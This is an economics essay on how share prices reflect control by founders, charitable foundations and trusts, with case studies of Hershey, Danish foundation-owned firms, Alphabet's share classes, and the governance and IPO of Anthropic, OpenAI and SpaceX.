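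The last column shows the dilution that results from each price cut, meaning the fall in existing owners' share of the company when it issues new shares. If the company is valued at the full $1 trillion before the sale, new investors who put in $80 billion get 7.4% of a company worth $1.08 trillion. If the required return rises by 2.5 points, the company is worth only $615 billion before the sale, and $80 billion buys 11.5% of the enlarged company. New investors would get the same 11.5% if lower expected payouts, rather than a higher required return, cut the price by 38%.

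The extra cost grows if the company has to raise money repeatedly. If it raised $80 billion five times, starting from the same value each time, its original owners would keep 68% of the company at a required return of 10% but only 54% at 12.5%.

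## Share prices when a foundation or trust holds control

Investors who buy low-vote shares from a founder worry mainly that the founder will get rich at their expense. The founders of Carlsberg, the Danish brewer, and Hershey, the American chocolate maker, each gave control of the company to a body that has a charitable purpose and no owners. Similar bodies control listed companies in several other countries. The share prices of these companies reflect what investors think of a controller with a mission more directly than the share prices of founder-led companies do.

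### How a purpose changes the predictions

A charitable foundation that controls a company has no owner to enrich, but it may have the company keep an unprofitable factory open or turn down a lucrative customer. If the foundation's charter forbids it to sell its controlling stake, nobody can buy the company to run it better.

The table shows which way each feature should push the three quantities, other things equal.

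| Feature of the controller | Voting premium | Control discount | Required return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No private owner to enrich | lower | smaller | little change |
| Spends company money on a mission | little change | larger | higher if the spending is fixed |
| Holds little or no equity | little change | larger | little change |
| Never sells | close to zero | larger | slightly lower |

The last entry is there because takeovers are more common when the economy is strong. Shares that can't attract a bid miss out on gains that mostly come in good times, so they are a little less sensitive to the economy.

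The voting premium should therefore be lower than at a founder's company, but the control discount could be larger or smaller. The discount depends on whether the mission costs shareholders more than a founder would have taken in private benefits, and on how much they lose when nobody can bid for the company.

### Votes in Danish companies

Denmark has the most foundation control relative to the size of its market. Foundation-controlled companies account for the bulk of Danish stock market value, according to *The Performance of Danish Foundation Owned Companies* (2023). The foundations themselves own much less, a sixth of the value of the Copenhagen exchange according to Thomsen and Rose's *Foundation ownership and financial performance* (2002). Nenova's figure for the value of control votes in Denmark, 0.8% of company value, therefore probably comes partly from foundation-controlled companies.

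Foundations control both Carlsberg and the shipping group A.P. Møller-Mærsk, and both companies list their high-vote and low-vote shares. Comparing the prices of a company's two share classes can't reveal much about the cost of that control. The Carlsberg Foundation has more than half of the brewer's votes, so any price gap between its two classes would mostly reflect how easily each one trades.

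Foundations sometimes sell the companies they control. Thomsen and Rose mention the Wellcome foundation in Britain, which sold its drug business to Glaxo. Where a charter allows a sale, a vote may still have some takeover value, and all of the company's shares should gain when a sale becomes likely. At Hershey, the trust called off a proposed sale eight weeks after investors learned of it.

### The sale that Hershey's trustees abandoned

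The Milton Hershey School Trust, which funds a boarding school for about 1,700 children from poor families, owns roughly 30% of Hershey's shares and has more than 75% of the votes. More than half of the trust's wealth was in Hershey, and in 2002 the trustees decided to sell the controlling stake to spread the risk. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who supervises the state's charitable trusts and was running for governor, sued to stop the sale because he expected it to cost local jobs. A court temporarily blocked the sale, and the trustees gave up.

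Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, measured how the share price responded to each piece of news. They first used the previous 100 trading days to estimate how Hershey's shares normally moved with the market. They then calculated, for each day,

abnormal return = actual return − (constant + sensitivity × market return)

On the day the *Wall Street Journal* reported the plan, the shares rose 25.3%. The expected return, given the market's movement, was -0.2%, so the abnormal return was 25.5%.

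| Date in 2002 | News | Closing price | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 24 | none | $62.50 | – |
| July 25 | newspaper reports the planned sale | $78.30 | +25.5% |
| September 4 | court blocks the sale for now | $72.51 | −4.7% |
| September 18 | first trading day after trustees give up | $65.00 | −11.8% |

Chance does not plausibly explain the two largest movements. Hershey's abnormal returns were typically about 1.2% a day, and Klick and Sitkoff found nothing comparable when they ran the same calculation for 600 randomly chosen days. The reaction to the court order is less certain because it was significant only at the 9% level by that test. Shares in three other food companies also rose unusually on July 25, perhaps because of unrelated news. Adjusting for this lowers Hershey's gain to 22.6%.

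Klick and Sitkoff conclude that blocking the sale of Hershey destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholder wealth, $850 million of it the Hershey Trust's own. They overstate both figures by applying the 25.5% gain to the company's value after the share price jumped instead of before. The corrected gain is about $2.2 billion, with about $690 million for the Trust and $1.5 billion for the other shareholders. The price before the news was 20% below the price after it, and this difference is the control discount.

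The shares might have been worth more if a sale had been certain. Wrigley, the chewing gum maker, eventually bid $89 a share. If investors expected an offer of that size from the start, the price on July 25 implied a 60% chance of a sale, and the price before the news was 30% below what a buyer would pay.

### Why the Hershey discount is probably too high

Shares in almost any company jump when its owners put it up for sale, whoever controls it. Hershey's 20% jump is the difference in share price between a company that nobody can buy and one that somebody is about to buy. An ordinary company's share price is somewhere in between, because its investors have a small chance of receiving a bid.

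Suppose two otherwise identical companies are each worth $60 a share without a takeover and $84 to a buyer. The first has no controller, and investors see a 10% chance of a bid, so its shares trade at $62.40. The second is controlled by a trust that investors believe will never sell, so its shares trade at $60, a control discount of a little under 4%. If the trust then unexpectedly announces a certain sale, the shares will rise by 40% to $84. An event study would record the 40% rise, even though the trust's control had lowered the share price by only about 4% relative to the first company.

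Klick and Sitkoff consider the possibility that a buyer would have paid extra for control for its own reasons, such as a wish to build an empire. They argue that this wouldn't excuse the trustees, who could have sold at the higher price at any time and used the money for the school. This is a good answer to a question about trustees' duties, but it doesn't tell an investor how much trust control lowers the share price.

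There is some evidence that the Trust also affected how managers ran Hershey. After the Second World War, Milton Hershey's successor worried so much about exposing the school to swings in cocoa prices that he rationed chocolate and built silos for a reserve of beans instead of expanding to meet demand. Klick and Sitkoff think this is partly why the company never matched the international reach of Mars, Nestlé and Cadbury. But they acknowledge that share prices can't separate the effect of cautious trustees from the general benefit of exposing managers to takeovers.

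The case also shows that a controlling trust may not have the final say over whether the company is sold. Hershey's trustees wanted to sell, but an elected official stopped them. They later promised in writing to notify the attorney general's office before any future sale. Investors estimating the chance of a takeover at such a company have to consider the politics of the trust's supervisor as well as the wishes of the trustees.

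### When foundations trim or add to a stake

Smaller changes in ownership are more common than a sale of the whole company. Between 1993 and 2016, foundations with stakes in 29 listed companies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland announced 41 increases and 40 reductions in those stakes. When a foundation announced a reduction, the share price rose an average of 2.2% more than expected from the market's movement over the four days starting with the announcement. Increases had no clear effect.

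The price reaction seems to be related to foundations specifically, not just to investors wanting more shares available to trade. When other large shareholders in the same companies reduced their stakes, prices didn't rise and may have fallen slightly.

It is unclear whether the share price gains after foundations reduced their stakes had much to do with control. The gains were larger where the foundation had owned less than 25% of the company, which in Germany is too little to block changes to the charter. If investors were welcoming the end of foundation control, the gains should have been larger where the foundation had owned more, unless foundations with large stakes usually stayed in control after reducing them. Prices also did not fall when foundations increased their stakes, which is hard to explain if investors dislike foundations. Some reductions coincided with other important news.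 In 2013, for example, the Krupp foundation lost its blocking minority in the steelmaker ThyssenKrupp because it did not take part in a share issue, which affects the price whoever the shareholders are.

A gain of 2.2% therefore suggests that investors are mildly skeptical of foundations as shareholders. It can't be scaled up to estimate what full control costs.

### Valuations under foundation control

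Foundation-owned companies mostly perform about as well as others. Economists have long expected them to perform badly because a foundation's managers answer to people who don't keep the profits. Thomsen reviewed the international evidence in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2018) and found financial results comparable to those of other private companies. Thomsen and Rose found that, among companies listed in Copenhagen between 1996 and 1999, those under foundation control had a Tobin's q at least as high as the others.

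*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) is the largest comparison, and its results are more favorable still. It covers 296 listed companies around the world from 2001 to 2020. In 97 of them, a foundation was the largest owner and had at least 20% of the votes. The others were companies of similar size in the same industries. Average q was 1.63 under foundation control and 1.32 in the other companies, and adjusting for industry and other company characteristics widened the gap to about 0.5. Profits before interest, tax and depreciation were also higher under foundation control, by 2% to 3% of assets.

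Schröder and Thomsen estimated that foundation-controlled companies had an average advantage of 0.5 in q, enough to raise an ordinary company's value by more than a third. At the median, the difference was only 0.07, or about 5%. The estimates differ partly because the median one doesn't adjust for industry, but even the unadjusted difference in averages, 0.31, is more than four times as large. A few very highly valued companies seem to account for most of the advantage.

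The comparison companies also tend to be in different countries from the foundation-controlled ones. The United States and Japan supply 48% of the yearly observations on ordinary companies but only 4% of those on foundation-controlled companies, most of which are in Denmark, India, Austria, Sweden and Germany. If Japanese companies have low valuations for local reasons, foundation-controlled companies elsewhere will look highly valued by comparison. Schröder and Thomsen report similar results when they also match companies by country, which reduces this concern.

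Selection is harder to deal with. Founders rarely create a foundation to preserve a failing business, so foundations start with better companies than average. Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations in their data had held their stakes for an average of 44 years, and that few founders can see that far ahead. They also found that results were no weaker where control was older. But they identified the companies from 2020 ownership data and traced them backwards, so their list would omit a company that went bankrupt in 2008 or whose foundation sold out after years of poor results. The foundations with the oldest holdings have gone the longest without such a bankruptcy or sale.

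The Carlsberg Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which both control large companies, helped fund the research.

Acquisitions were another test, because managers are tempted to overpay for other companies when nobody watches them closely. In the seven days around an announcement, the buyer's shares gained 1.2% more than the market if a foundation controlled the buyer, and 0.9% more if not. Schröder and Thomsen put the difference at 4.5 percentage points after adjusting for the type of deal, the country and the target's industry. That estimate deserves some suspicion, because they had only 196 deals and the adjustment raised the difference from 0.3 points to 4.5. The raw figures alone show that investors did not regard foundation-controlled buyers as unusually wasteful.

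### How a mission can pay for part of itself

One explanation for the good results, described by Thomsen and Rose, is that customers sometimes prefer a seller with less interest in profit. A buyer who can't judge a product's quality worries that the seller will cut corners, and an owner who gains little from cutting corners is easier to trust. This should matter more for medicines than for products whose quality is easy to judge. Schröder and Thomsen found a larger advantage in health care, medical equipment and pharmaceuticals than in other industries, although a few very successful drug companies would produce the same pattern.

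Employees may also accept lower pay to work for a cause. In the same data, labor costs per employee were lower at the foundation-controlled companies. But earlier Danish research found higher wages at such companies, so this saving may not be typical.

Outside shareholders recover some of what a mission costs them only to the extent that it improves the business, for example by attracting customers or lowering the wage bill. They get no such compensation from a mission that customers and employees don't care about, or from one that requires the company to sell less.

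### Charities compared with families

Some foundations exist to support the founder's family, while others give their money to research, education or the poor. Both kinds hold shares but have no owners themselves, so comparing them helps separate the effect of a charitable purpose from the effect of the legal form.

Studies disagree about whether companies perform better under charitable foundations. Among the foundation-controlled companies in Schröder and Thomsen's data, some of them unlisted, those with a charitable controller earned about 5 to 6 cents more on each dollar of sales. Their return on assets was also about a percentage point higher, but that difference could easily be due to chance. *Performance of foundation-owned firms in Germany* (2020) found the opposite, with better accounting results under family foundations and even better results where the family helped run or supervise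 the company.

Both comparisons use accounting profits rather than share prices, so they don't directly measure a control discount. They do suggest that a charitable purpose has no large and consistent effect on a company's earnings. In Germany, the advantage of family foundations may come from relatives who know the business, since charities often choose trustees with other kinds of experience.

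### Supervision without an owner

A foundation can limit the damage from weak incentives by keeping its board separate from the company's managers. Hansmann and Thomsen found that companies performed better where the two were more separate. They call the members of such a board "virtual owners" because these members see roughly the same information as a profit-seeking outside owner and face decisions framed in much the same way. A board full of the company's executives would find it harder to ask whether the company was earning enough.

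Foundations are patient with managers, perhaps too patient. Thomsen and co-authors found that companies controlled by industrial foundations replaced managers less often than other companies, borrowed less and survived longer.

In late 2025, the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced most of the board of Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of diabetes and obesity drugs. The share price around that time is a poor measure of what investors thought of foundation control. Replacing a board shows that the controller is willing to act, but it also suggests that the controller thinks the business is in serious trouble. A fall in the price could mean that investors disliked the foundation's intervention or that they had just learned how worried it was. Investors were also revising their forecasts for obesity drugs in the same period.

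### Risk and the required return

Thomsen and Rose provide the most direct evidence on returns. After adjusting for risk, they found that shares in Danish companies under foundation control did at least as well as others. This doesn't settle whether investors require a different return, because four years of data is far too little to reveal a cost of equity one or two percentage points higher.

The 2008 financial crisis offers a hint about the risk of foundation-controlled companies, though one crisis is not much evidence. Schröder and Thomsen find that these companies' q, relative to similar companies, was about 0.38 higher after the crisis than before it. Shares that hold up when the economy is weak should have a lower required return. The companies also seem to have laid off fewer people, though this result is statistically weak. Reeb argues that keeping promises to employees in a slump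 makes the shares of American family companies riskier, so it is a little surprising that foundation companies' valuations recovered so well.

Low debt should also reduce the return shareholders require, whether or not investors like foundations. If a company's investors as a whole need to earn 8% and its lenders accept 5%, shareholders must earn 10% when debt makes up 40% of the company's value, but only 8.75% when it makes up 20%. The overall cost of capital is the same in both cases because having less of the cheaper debt offsets the lower return on equity.

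In Schröder and Thomsen's data, debt averaged 21% of assets at foundation-controlled companies and 23% at other companies. On the assumptions above, that difference would lower the cost of equity by only about 10 basis points. This reduction comes from the company's borrowing policy and shouldn't count as evidence that investors trust the controller.

Thomsen and Rose point out that a foundation with money of its own can always buy other shares and bonds. It therefore has a reason to ask whether a new factory will earn more than the market would, even if it only wants more money for its charitable work later. This gives the company a sensible hurdle for its investments. A controller with no money to invest elsewhere doesn't face that choice.

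### A controller with no equity

Most of the foundations in this research own a large part of the company and depend on its dividends for income. They can usually pursue their charitable purpose without making the company do anything unusual. The Hershey Trust, for example, funds a school, and the simplest way to get that funding is for Hershey to earn more and pay the money out as dividends.

Suppose a foundation owns 30% of a company and wants $30 million for its grants. The company pays a $100 million dividend, and the other shareholders receive $70 million of it. Now suppose a trust elects the directors but owns no shares. It receives no dividends, so it can pursue its purpose only through the company's actions. If it wants $30 million spent on the mission, the company spends the money and shareholders bear the whole cost.

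The good valuations of foundation-controlled companies in Denmark and elsewhere are weak evidence about a trust without equity, because such a trust lacks the need for dividends that protects a foundation's outside investors. In American dual-class companies, value rises with insiders' share of the cash-flow rights, which fits this reasoning. Schröder and Thomsen similarly found that when a charitable foundation's share of a company rose by ten percentage points, return on assets rose by about one point.

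A more detailed version of their estimate is U-shaped, with valuations lowest when the foundation owns somewhat less than 30% and higher on either side. The curve can't be used to predict how investors would value a company whose controlling charity has the votes but none of the equity, because the data contain no clear case of one. Most of the companies at the zero end of the curve have no charitable foundation in control at all, so their higher valuations don't show that a foundation with no shares would do less harm than one with a moderate stake.

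Some of the costs at Hershey would disappear if the trust held votes but no economic stake. A trust that doesn't depend on dividends has no reason to hoard cocoa beans to protect its income, and it might accept more business risk than a foundation with most of its wealth in one company. It also has no financial reason to look for a buyer. Hershey's trustees tried to give up control because they wanted to diversify, and they stood to gain about $690 million from the rise in the share price.

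Distance from management is easier to reproduce, because a company can appoint trustees who have never worked for it, as Anthropic's charter-based trust is meant to do with its independent members. But the virtual owners in Hansmann and Thomsen's account look at the company much as an investor would, and a dividend is one of the simplest ways to tell whether a company is doing well. Trustees who receive no dividends need some other reason to notice when managers waste money, and outside shareholders would have to rely on them to do so.

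## What the share prices of AI developers show

Among the leading AI developers, Alphabet, Google's parent company, has by far the longest public record of prices for a voting and a non-voting share. Its Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class C shares carry none. Both trade on the stock exchange and receive the same dividends. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of a third class, which doesn't trade and carries ten votes a share, giving them just over half of all the votes.

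### Alphabet's two prices

Google created its non-voting Class C shares in April 2014 by giving shareholders one for every share they held. It could then use Class C shares to pay employees and buy companies without diluting the founders' votes. Shareholders had sued over the plan, and Google settled by promising to compensate Class C holders if their shares traded at least 1% below Class A on average over the first year. Google would have to pay a fifth of the average gap if it was between 1% and 2%, rising in steps to the full gap if it was 5% or more.

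In 2015 Google paid about $522 million, roughly 0.27% of the value of the Class C shares, which implies an average price gap of about 1.4%. The promise of compensation gave investors a reason to pay more for Class C, so the gap might have been a little wider without it.

These are closing prices at the end of selected years. (Alphabet split each share into 20 in 2022.)

| Year | Class A, one vote | Class C, no vote | Voting premium |
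|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $530.66 | $526.40 | 0.8% |
| 2016 | $792.45 | $771.82 | 2.7% |
| 2019 | $1,339.39 | $1,337.02 | 0.2% |
| 2022 | $88.23 | $88.73 | −0.6% |
| 2024 | $189.30 | $190.44 | −0.6% |

A premium near zero is what theory predicts when nobody can outvote the controller, and nobody can while Page and Brin vote together.

The 2.7% premium in 2016 is harder to explain this way, because the founders' majority was about as secure then as it is now. Alphabet may have helped to eliminate the premium by buying back only Class C shares for several years after 2015, which would raise their price relative to Class A. The small negative premiums probably also come from trading conditions, since a vote that shareholders can ignore shouldn't lower a share's price.

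None of these figures shows what the founders' control costs, because any such cost would lower both prices together.

### Anthropic's five classes

A trust and the founders share control of Anthropic. Its public shares, one of five classes, began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The table is based on the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). "General votes" are votes on matters put to shareholders as a whole, including the election of three of the seven directors.

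| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the public, the founders | one per share, but at most 49.9% of general votes in total | yes |
| N | business partners such as Amazon and Google | none, except where the law requires them | same as Class A |
| F (one share) | a company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | none |
| T (one share) | the Long-Term Benefit Trust | elects the other four directors | none |
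| E | employees other than the founders | certain limited matters only | none |

The trust has five seats, and its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Four trustees were in place at the listing, including Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the sitting trustees choose new ones by majority vote, and each serves a renewable one-year term.

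In a risk factor that Lichtenberg quotes, Anthropic warned that buyers of its public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes, "regardless of how they vote."

Class A votes might still matter in two situations. First, if no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. Second, the Class F share disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. Class A holders would then elect three directors, but the trust would still elect four, because the Class T share never expires.

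### A share without a vote, at the same price

Alongside the public offering, Anthropic sold 313,253,007 Class N shares to Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. They paid $83.00 a share, the same price the public paid for Class A, for a total of about $26.0 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

Large, well-informed companies paid as much for a Class N share, which has no vote, as the public paid for a Class A share, which has one. Anthropic paid its underwriters about 56 cents for each Class A share but nothing on the private sale of Class N shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*. It therefore received $83.00 for each Class N share and about $82.44 for each Class A share.

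This comparison has several weaknesses as a measure of what a vote is worth. The buyers never bargained over the difference between the classes. Each committed a dollar amount at whatever price the public offering set, which then determined how many shares it got. Google was using an option from an earlier financing agreement, and AMD was meeting part of a commitment it had made in July.

Class N shares also generally convert into Class A when their owner sells to an unaffiliated buyer. The owner therefore gives up the vote only while holding the share and can still sell at the Class A price. This links the values of the two classes much more tightly than at Alphabet, where a Class C share never gains a vote.

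The buyers also had larger concerns than the value of a vote. If a vote were worth 1% of the share price, they would have overpaid by about $260 million in total. Broadcom's part would have been $10 million, too little for it to quarrel over when Anthropic owes about $125 billion in rent over five years under a lease with Broadcom. Some large technology companies may even prefer shares without votes, because influence over a competitor can attract regulators' attention.

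Finally, the seven companies in the private sale paid $83 for shares they could eventually sell as Class A. Class A shares ended trading at $88.91 on November 20, the day the sale closed, which was 7% more than the companies had paid. They could therefore have come out ahead even if the missing vote made their shares worth a fair amount less than Class A.

Even a perfect comparison would show little about the cost of the trust, because the trust can outvote everyone else. Alphabet's share prices show little about the cost of Page and Brin's control for the same reason.

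### A mission cost that both classes share

To fund part of its mission spending, Anthropic put 846,840,960 Class N shares into its own Public Benefit Fund. At $83 a share, they were worth about $70 billion. A subsidiary holds them, so they don't yet count as outstanding for accounting purposes.

If the fund gives all of these shares away, every other shareholder's claim on the company will shrink by 6.4%. Class A and Class N holders lose the same fraction, so the gift doesn't show up in the difference between their prices. Investors could read about the fund before they bought, and presumably paid less for each share because of it. The company committed to the fund without the trust imposing it, but the fund still shows that a voting premium can fail to reflect a cost in the tens of billions.

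The size of other mission costs is not yet known. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A board that believed such a risk was imminent might withhold a very profitable model.

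It is unclear how likely investors thought that was. In October, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that Anthropic had played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety to sound like a normal company. Mowshowitz also described the trust as a good governance body rather than a safety body. Buyers who read the filing that way would have expected a mild trust and taken little off the price for the mission, so they would lose money if the trust turned out to be strict.

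### SpaceX and OpenAI

Elon Musk had full control of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, when it listed five months before Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), a legal analysis of OpenAI and Anthropic, reports that the foundation owned 26% of the company. Anthropic's founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, which together make up nearly 13% of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80% of that equity.

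| Controller | Power | Controller's loss when the company loses $1 of value |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk at SpaceX | more than 80% of votes | 42 cents |
| OpenAI Foundation | appoints every director | 26 cents |
| Anthropic's founders today | 50.1% of general votes, plus their Class A votes | 13 cents |
| Anthropic's founders after their gifts | the same Class F votes | under 3 cents |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | elects four of seven directors | nothing |

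American dual-class companies tend to be worth more when the controller holds more equity, and to lose value over time when the gap between the controller's votes and equity widens. On that evidence alone, outside shareholders should worry least about SpaceX's structure and most about Anthropic's trust. Anthropic's founders will also widen the gap by giving away shares, on a schedule that investors can foresee. Lichtenberg calculates that the founders could each give away 98% of their shares and still keep a say over the controlling vote.

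SpaceX's valuation can't test this. Most of the company's business is in rockets and satellites, and a higher price relative to sales could reflect those businesses, Musk's reputation or investor sentiment in June.

OpenAI had no public share price when Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, although observers already expected it to go public. Its Foundation has more power than Anthropic's trust. A Foundation committee can halt the release of a model. On questions of safety and security, OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Holders of two thirds of the other shares can remove up to a third of the directors in any year, but the Foundation can immediately name replacements.

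The attorneys general of Delaware and California insisted on most of these terms when they allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025. They can intervene if the Foundation neglects its mission, so investors in OpenAI, like those in Hershey, have to consider what elected officials might do.

### Predictions before the listing

Fried and Reiter expected this kind of control to be risky for investors. They found only three companies that had ever combined profit-seeking investors with self-appointed guardians of a mission likely to conflict sharply with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. The guardians at two of the three, in their view, endangered investors and achieved the opposite of what the guardians wanted.

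OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors lost their seats. OpenAI had no public shares at the time, so the crisis's effect on the company's value can't be measured from a market price.

For Ben & Jerry's, the available share price is that of its parent, Unilever. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted a board whose independent directors chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever on the brand's social mission. In July 2021 this board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it wouldn't renew the license of the company that made Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel. Several American states responded by selling their Unilever holdings. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports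 that Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week and by more than a fifth over the next six months, a loss of at least $20 billion.

The politics of Unilever's ice cream business can't account for all of that decline. In the same week, Unilever warned that rising costs were squeezing its profits. The six months also include January 2022, when its shares fell sharply after news of its bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer business. The episode is better evidence that guardians can harm a parent company many times the size of their own company than of how much harm they can do.

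Before Anthropic listed, Fried told Gioino that its trust could "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business, because managers and investors would need the agreement of the trust or its directors. He was more pessimistic about OpenAI, and suggested that the company might ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 terms if its structure kept it from listing at a reasonable valuation. He did not estimate the discount in either remark, and investors had little basis for an estimate. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, written for a marketplace in private shares, there was "no precedent at this scale" for trustees without a stake electing most of the board.

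Other scholars worry that guardians will do too little rather than too much. They expect most disputes to be settled in favor of profit, because the guardians depend on investors for money and on employees who are paid in shares. That would disappoint anyone relying on the trust for safety, but it would be good for shareholders, because a trust that never prevails doesn't lose them any money.

Fried and Reiter thought Anthropic much safer for investors than OpenAI. Anthropic's trust had fewer powers, its directors never had to ignore profit, and a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. Fried expected the trustees to back down rather than risk dismissal. The table of controllers' equity suggests the opposite ranking, because the Foundation's 26% stake makes it look like the better partner. Fried and Reiter accept that this stake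 gives the Foundation's directors some reason to care about profit, but they put more weight on whether investors can remove the guardians.

The new share classes changed that protection. Fried and Reiter expected a listing to dilute the founders and make it harder for them to shield the trust from other shareholders. Instead, the Class F share gave the founders a majority of general votes, which new shares can't dilute, until fewer than three of them remain in their company. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If that is right, outside investors have to hope that the founders, who created the trust, will restrain it for them.

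The two schools of thought can also both be right about different years. Suppose investors require a 10% return on a company whose payouts they expect to grow by 6% a year, and see a 2% chance each year that its guardians will do something that permanently cuts payouts by a quarter. The shares should then be worth about 12% less than without that risk. Yet there is an 82% chance that ten years will pass without such an event. Ben & Jerry's went two decades without an open conflict, so early years without one at Anthropic would be weak evidence that the discount should be zero.

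### Strong demand with control attached

On November 17, Anthropic and its existing shareholders planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78. They sold 980 million at $83 the next day, and another 147 million when the underwriters used their option to buy more. Including the private sale, the sales totaled $119.5 billion. Investors knew about the trust and the founders' votes when they bought.

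This is good evidence that trust control doesn't prevent a developer from raising very large sums, but the trust may still have lowered the value of the shares. If enough investors think the shares are worth $95 with the trust and $105 without it, they will be eager to buy at $83, and the offering will sell out even though the trust has lowered the value of the company by almost 10%.

Measuring the discount would require the price of a company with the same models, customers and staff but an ordinary board, and no such company exists. Founders control Alphabet and SpaceX, which also have large businesses outside AI, and a foundation controls OpenAI.

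Comparing prices relative to revenue doesn't solve the problem, because Anthropic's valuation depends on which shares one counts. Cape Fear Advisors' figures give $1.10 trillion for the shares outstanding after the offering and $1.51 trillion with all the further shares the company might issue. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate, so the company was worth either 16 or 22 times its yearly revenue. A control discount of 10% would be too small to detect given that difference.

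Amazon and Anthropic both had access to private information about Anthropic, but they valued the company differently. Amazon owns notes that convert into Anthropic shares. Before the listing, Amazon valued them in its accounts at about $79.44 a share, while Anthropic valued the same notes at $70.91. The trust's powers don't account for the difference, since they were the same in both calculations.

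Forecasts of growth matter even more. Anthropic's revenue was 45% higher in the third quarter than in the second. At that pace, quarterly revenue would be 4.4 times as large after a year, compared with 3.8 times at 40% growth a quarter. Investors whose forecasts of quarterly growth differ by five percentage points therefore differ by about 13% on quarterly revenue a year ahead. Investors also disagreed about costs. According to a summary of The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), the company was expected to burn billions of dollars in its first years on the market, although by Mowshowitz's count it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

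Investors focused on these larger questions. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) listed the company's lead in the AI race first, and noted that the lead could be short-lived because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion. In *Anthropic*, a note to investors published in June, Rolfes (2026) asked what the prospectus would have to show to justify a price of $965 billion.

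Private investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and at $965 billion in May. The trust has held its right to elect four of the seven directors since February. The higher valuation is not evidence that the trustees made the company more valuable or that their control cost investors nothing.

The public share price doesn't show the trust's effect separately from the founders' either. Anthropic issued the Class F share just before the offering closed, when the trust already had its board majority, so public investors have never priced the company with only one of the two in control. The founders might have raised the price because investors admire them, while the trust lowered it. The reverse is also possible, if investors see the trustees as a useful check on seven people who hold most of the votes and a small part of the equity.

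### Comparisons that could isolate the trust

The cleanest test of the discount was possible only before Anthropic's listing. Its bankers could have asked large investors how many shares they would buy at each price under two charters, one with the trust and one without, and treated both sets of orders as binding until the company chose a charter. The difference between the two resulting prices would have directly estimated the discount, because both prices would have been for the same company on the same day.

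Now that the shares trade, the best remaining evidence is how their price responds to unexpected news about the trust. A court might rule that the trust has less power over the board than investors thought, or the founders and employees might vote to change its terms. If the shares rose relative to those of other AI developers that day, this would suggest that investors had been discounting them because of the trust. A court ruling is more useful than a company decision, because a company may change its governance just when its business is in trouble.

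The same applies to OpenAI if it lists. A request to loosen the Foundation's control would probably come when the company was struggling to raise money, as Fried predicted, so the share price would react to both the request and the funding trouble. The attorneys general's answer would be a better test, provided investors were unsure what it would be. It would affect OpenAI but not Alphabet or SpaceX, whose share prices could be used to account for movements in the wider market.

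An event of this kind has to change investors' expectations a lot for its effect on the share price to be detectable. Suppose Anthropic would be worth $100 a share without the trust and $90 with it, and investors see a 10% chance that the trust will lose its power. The shares would then trade at $91. If a court decision raised that chance to 40%, they should rise to $94, a gain of 3.3%. Shares in a newly listed technology company can easily move that much on an ordinary day, so a single ruling might not reveal even a 10% discount.

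The founders' departure would eventually separate the two kinds of control, because the Class F share would lapse and the trust would remain. The effect on the share price would be hard to interpret, though, because the company would lose the founders themselves as well as their votes, and investors would have expected most of the departures.

A decision by the trust itself would show more about the trust's cost. If its directors held back a finished model against management's wishes, the fall in the share price would reflect the lost sales and any new fear of similar decisions. It would also reflect whatever investors had just learned about the model's danger, so a researcher would still need to find out what the market already knew.
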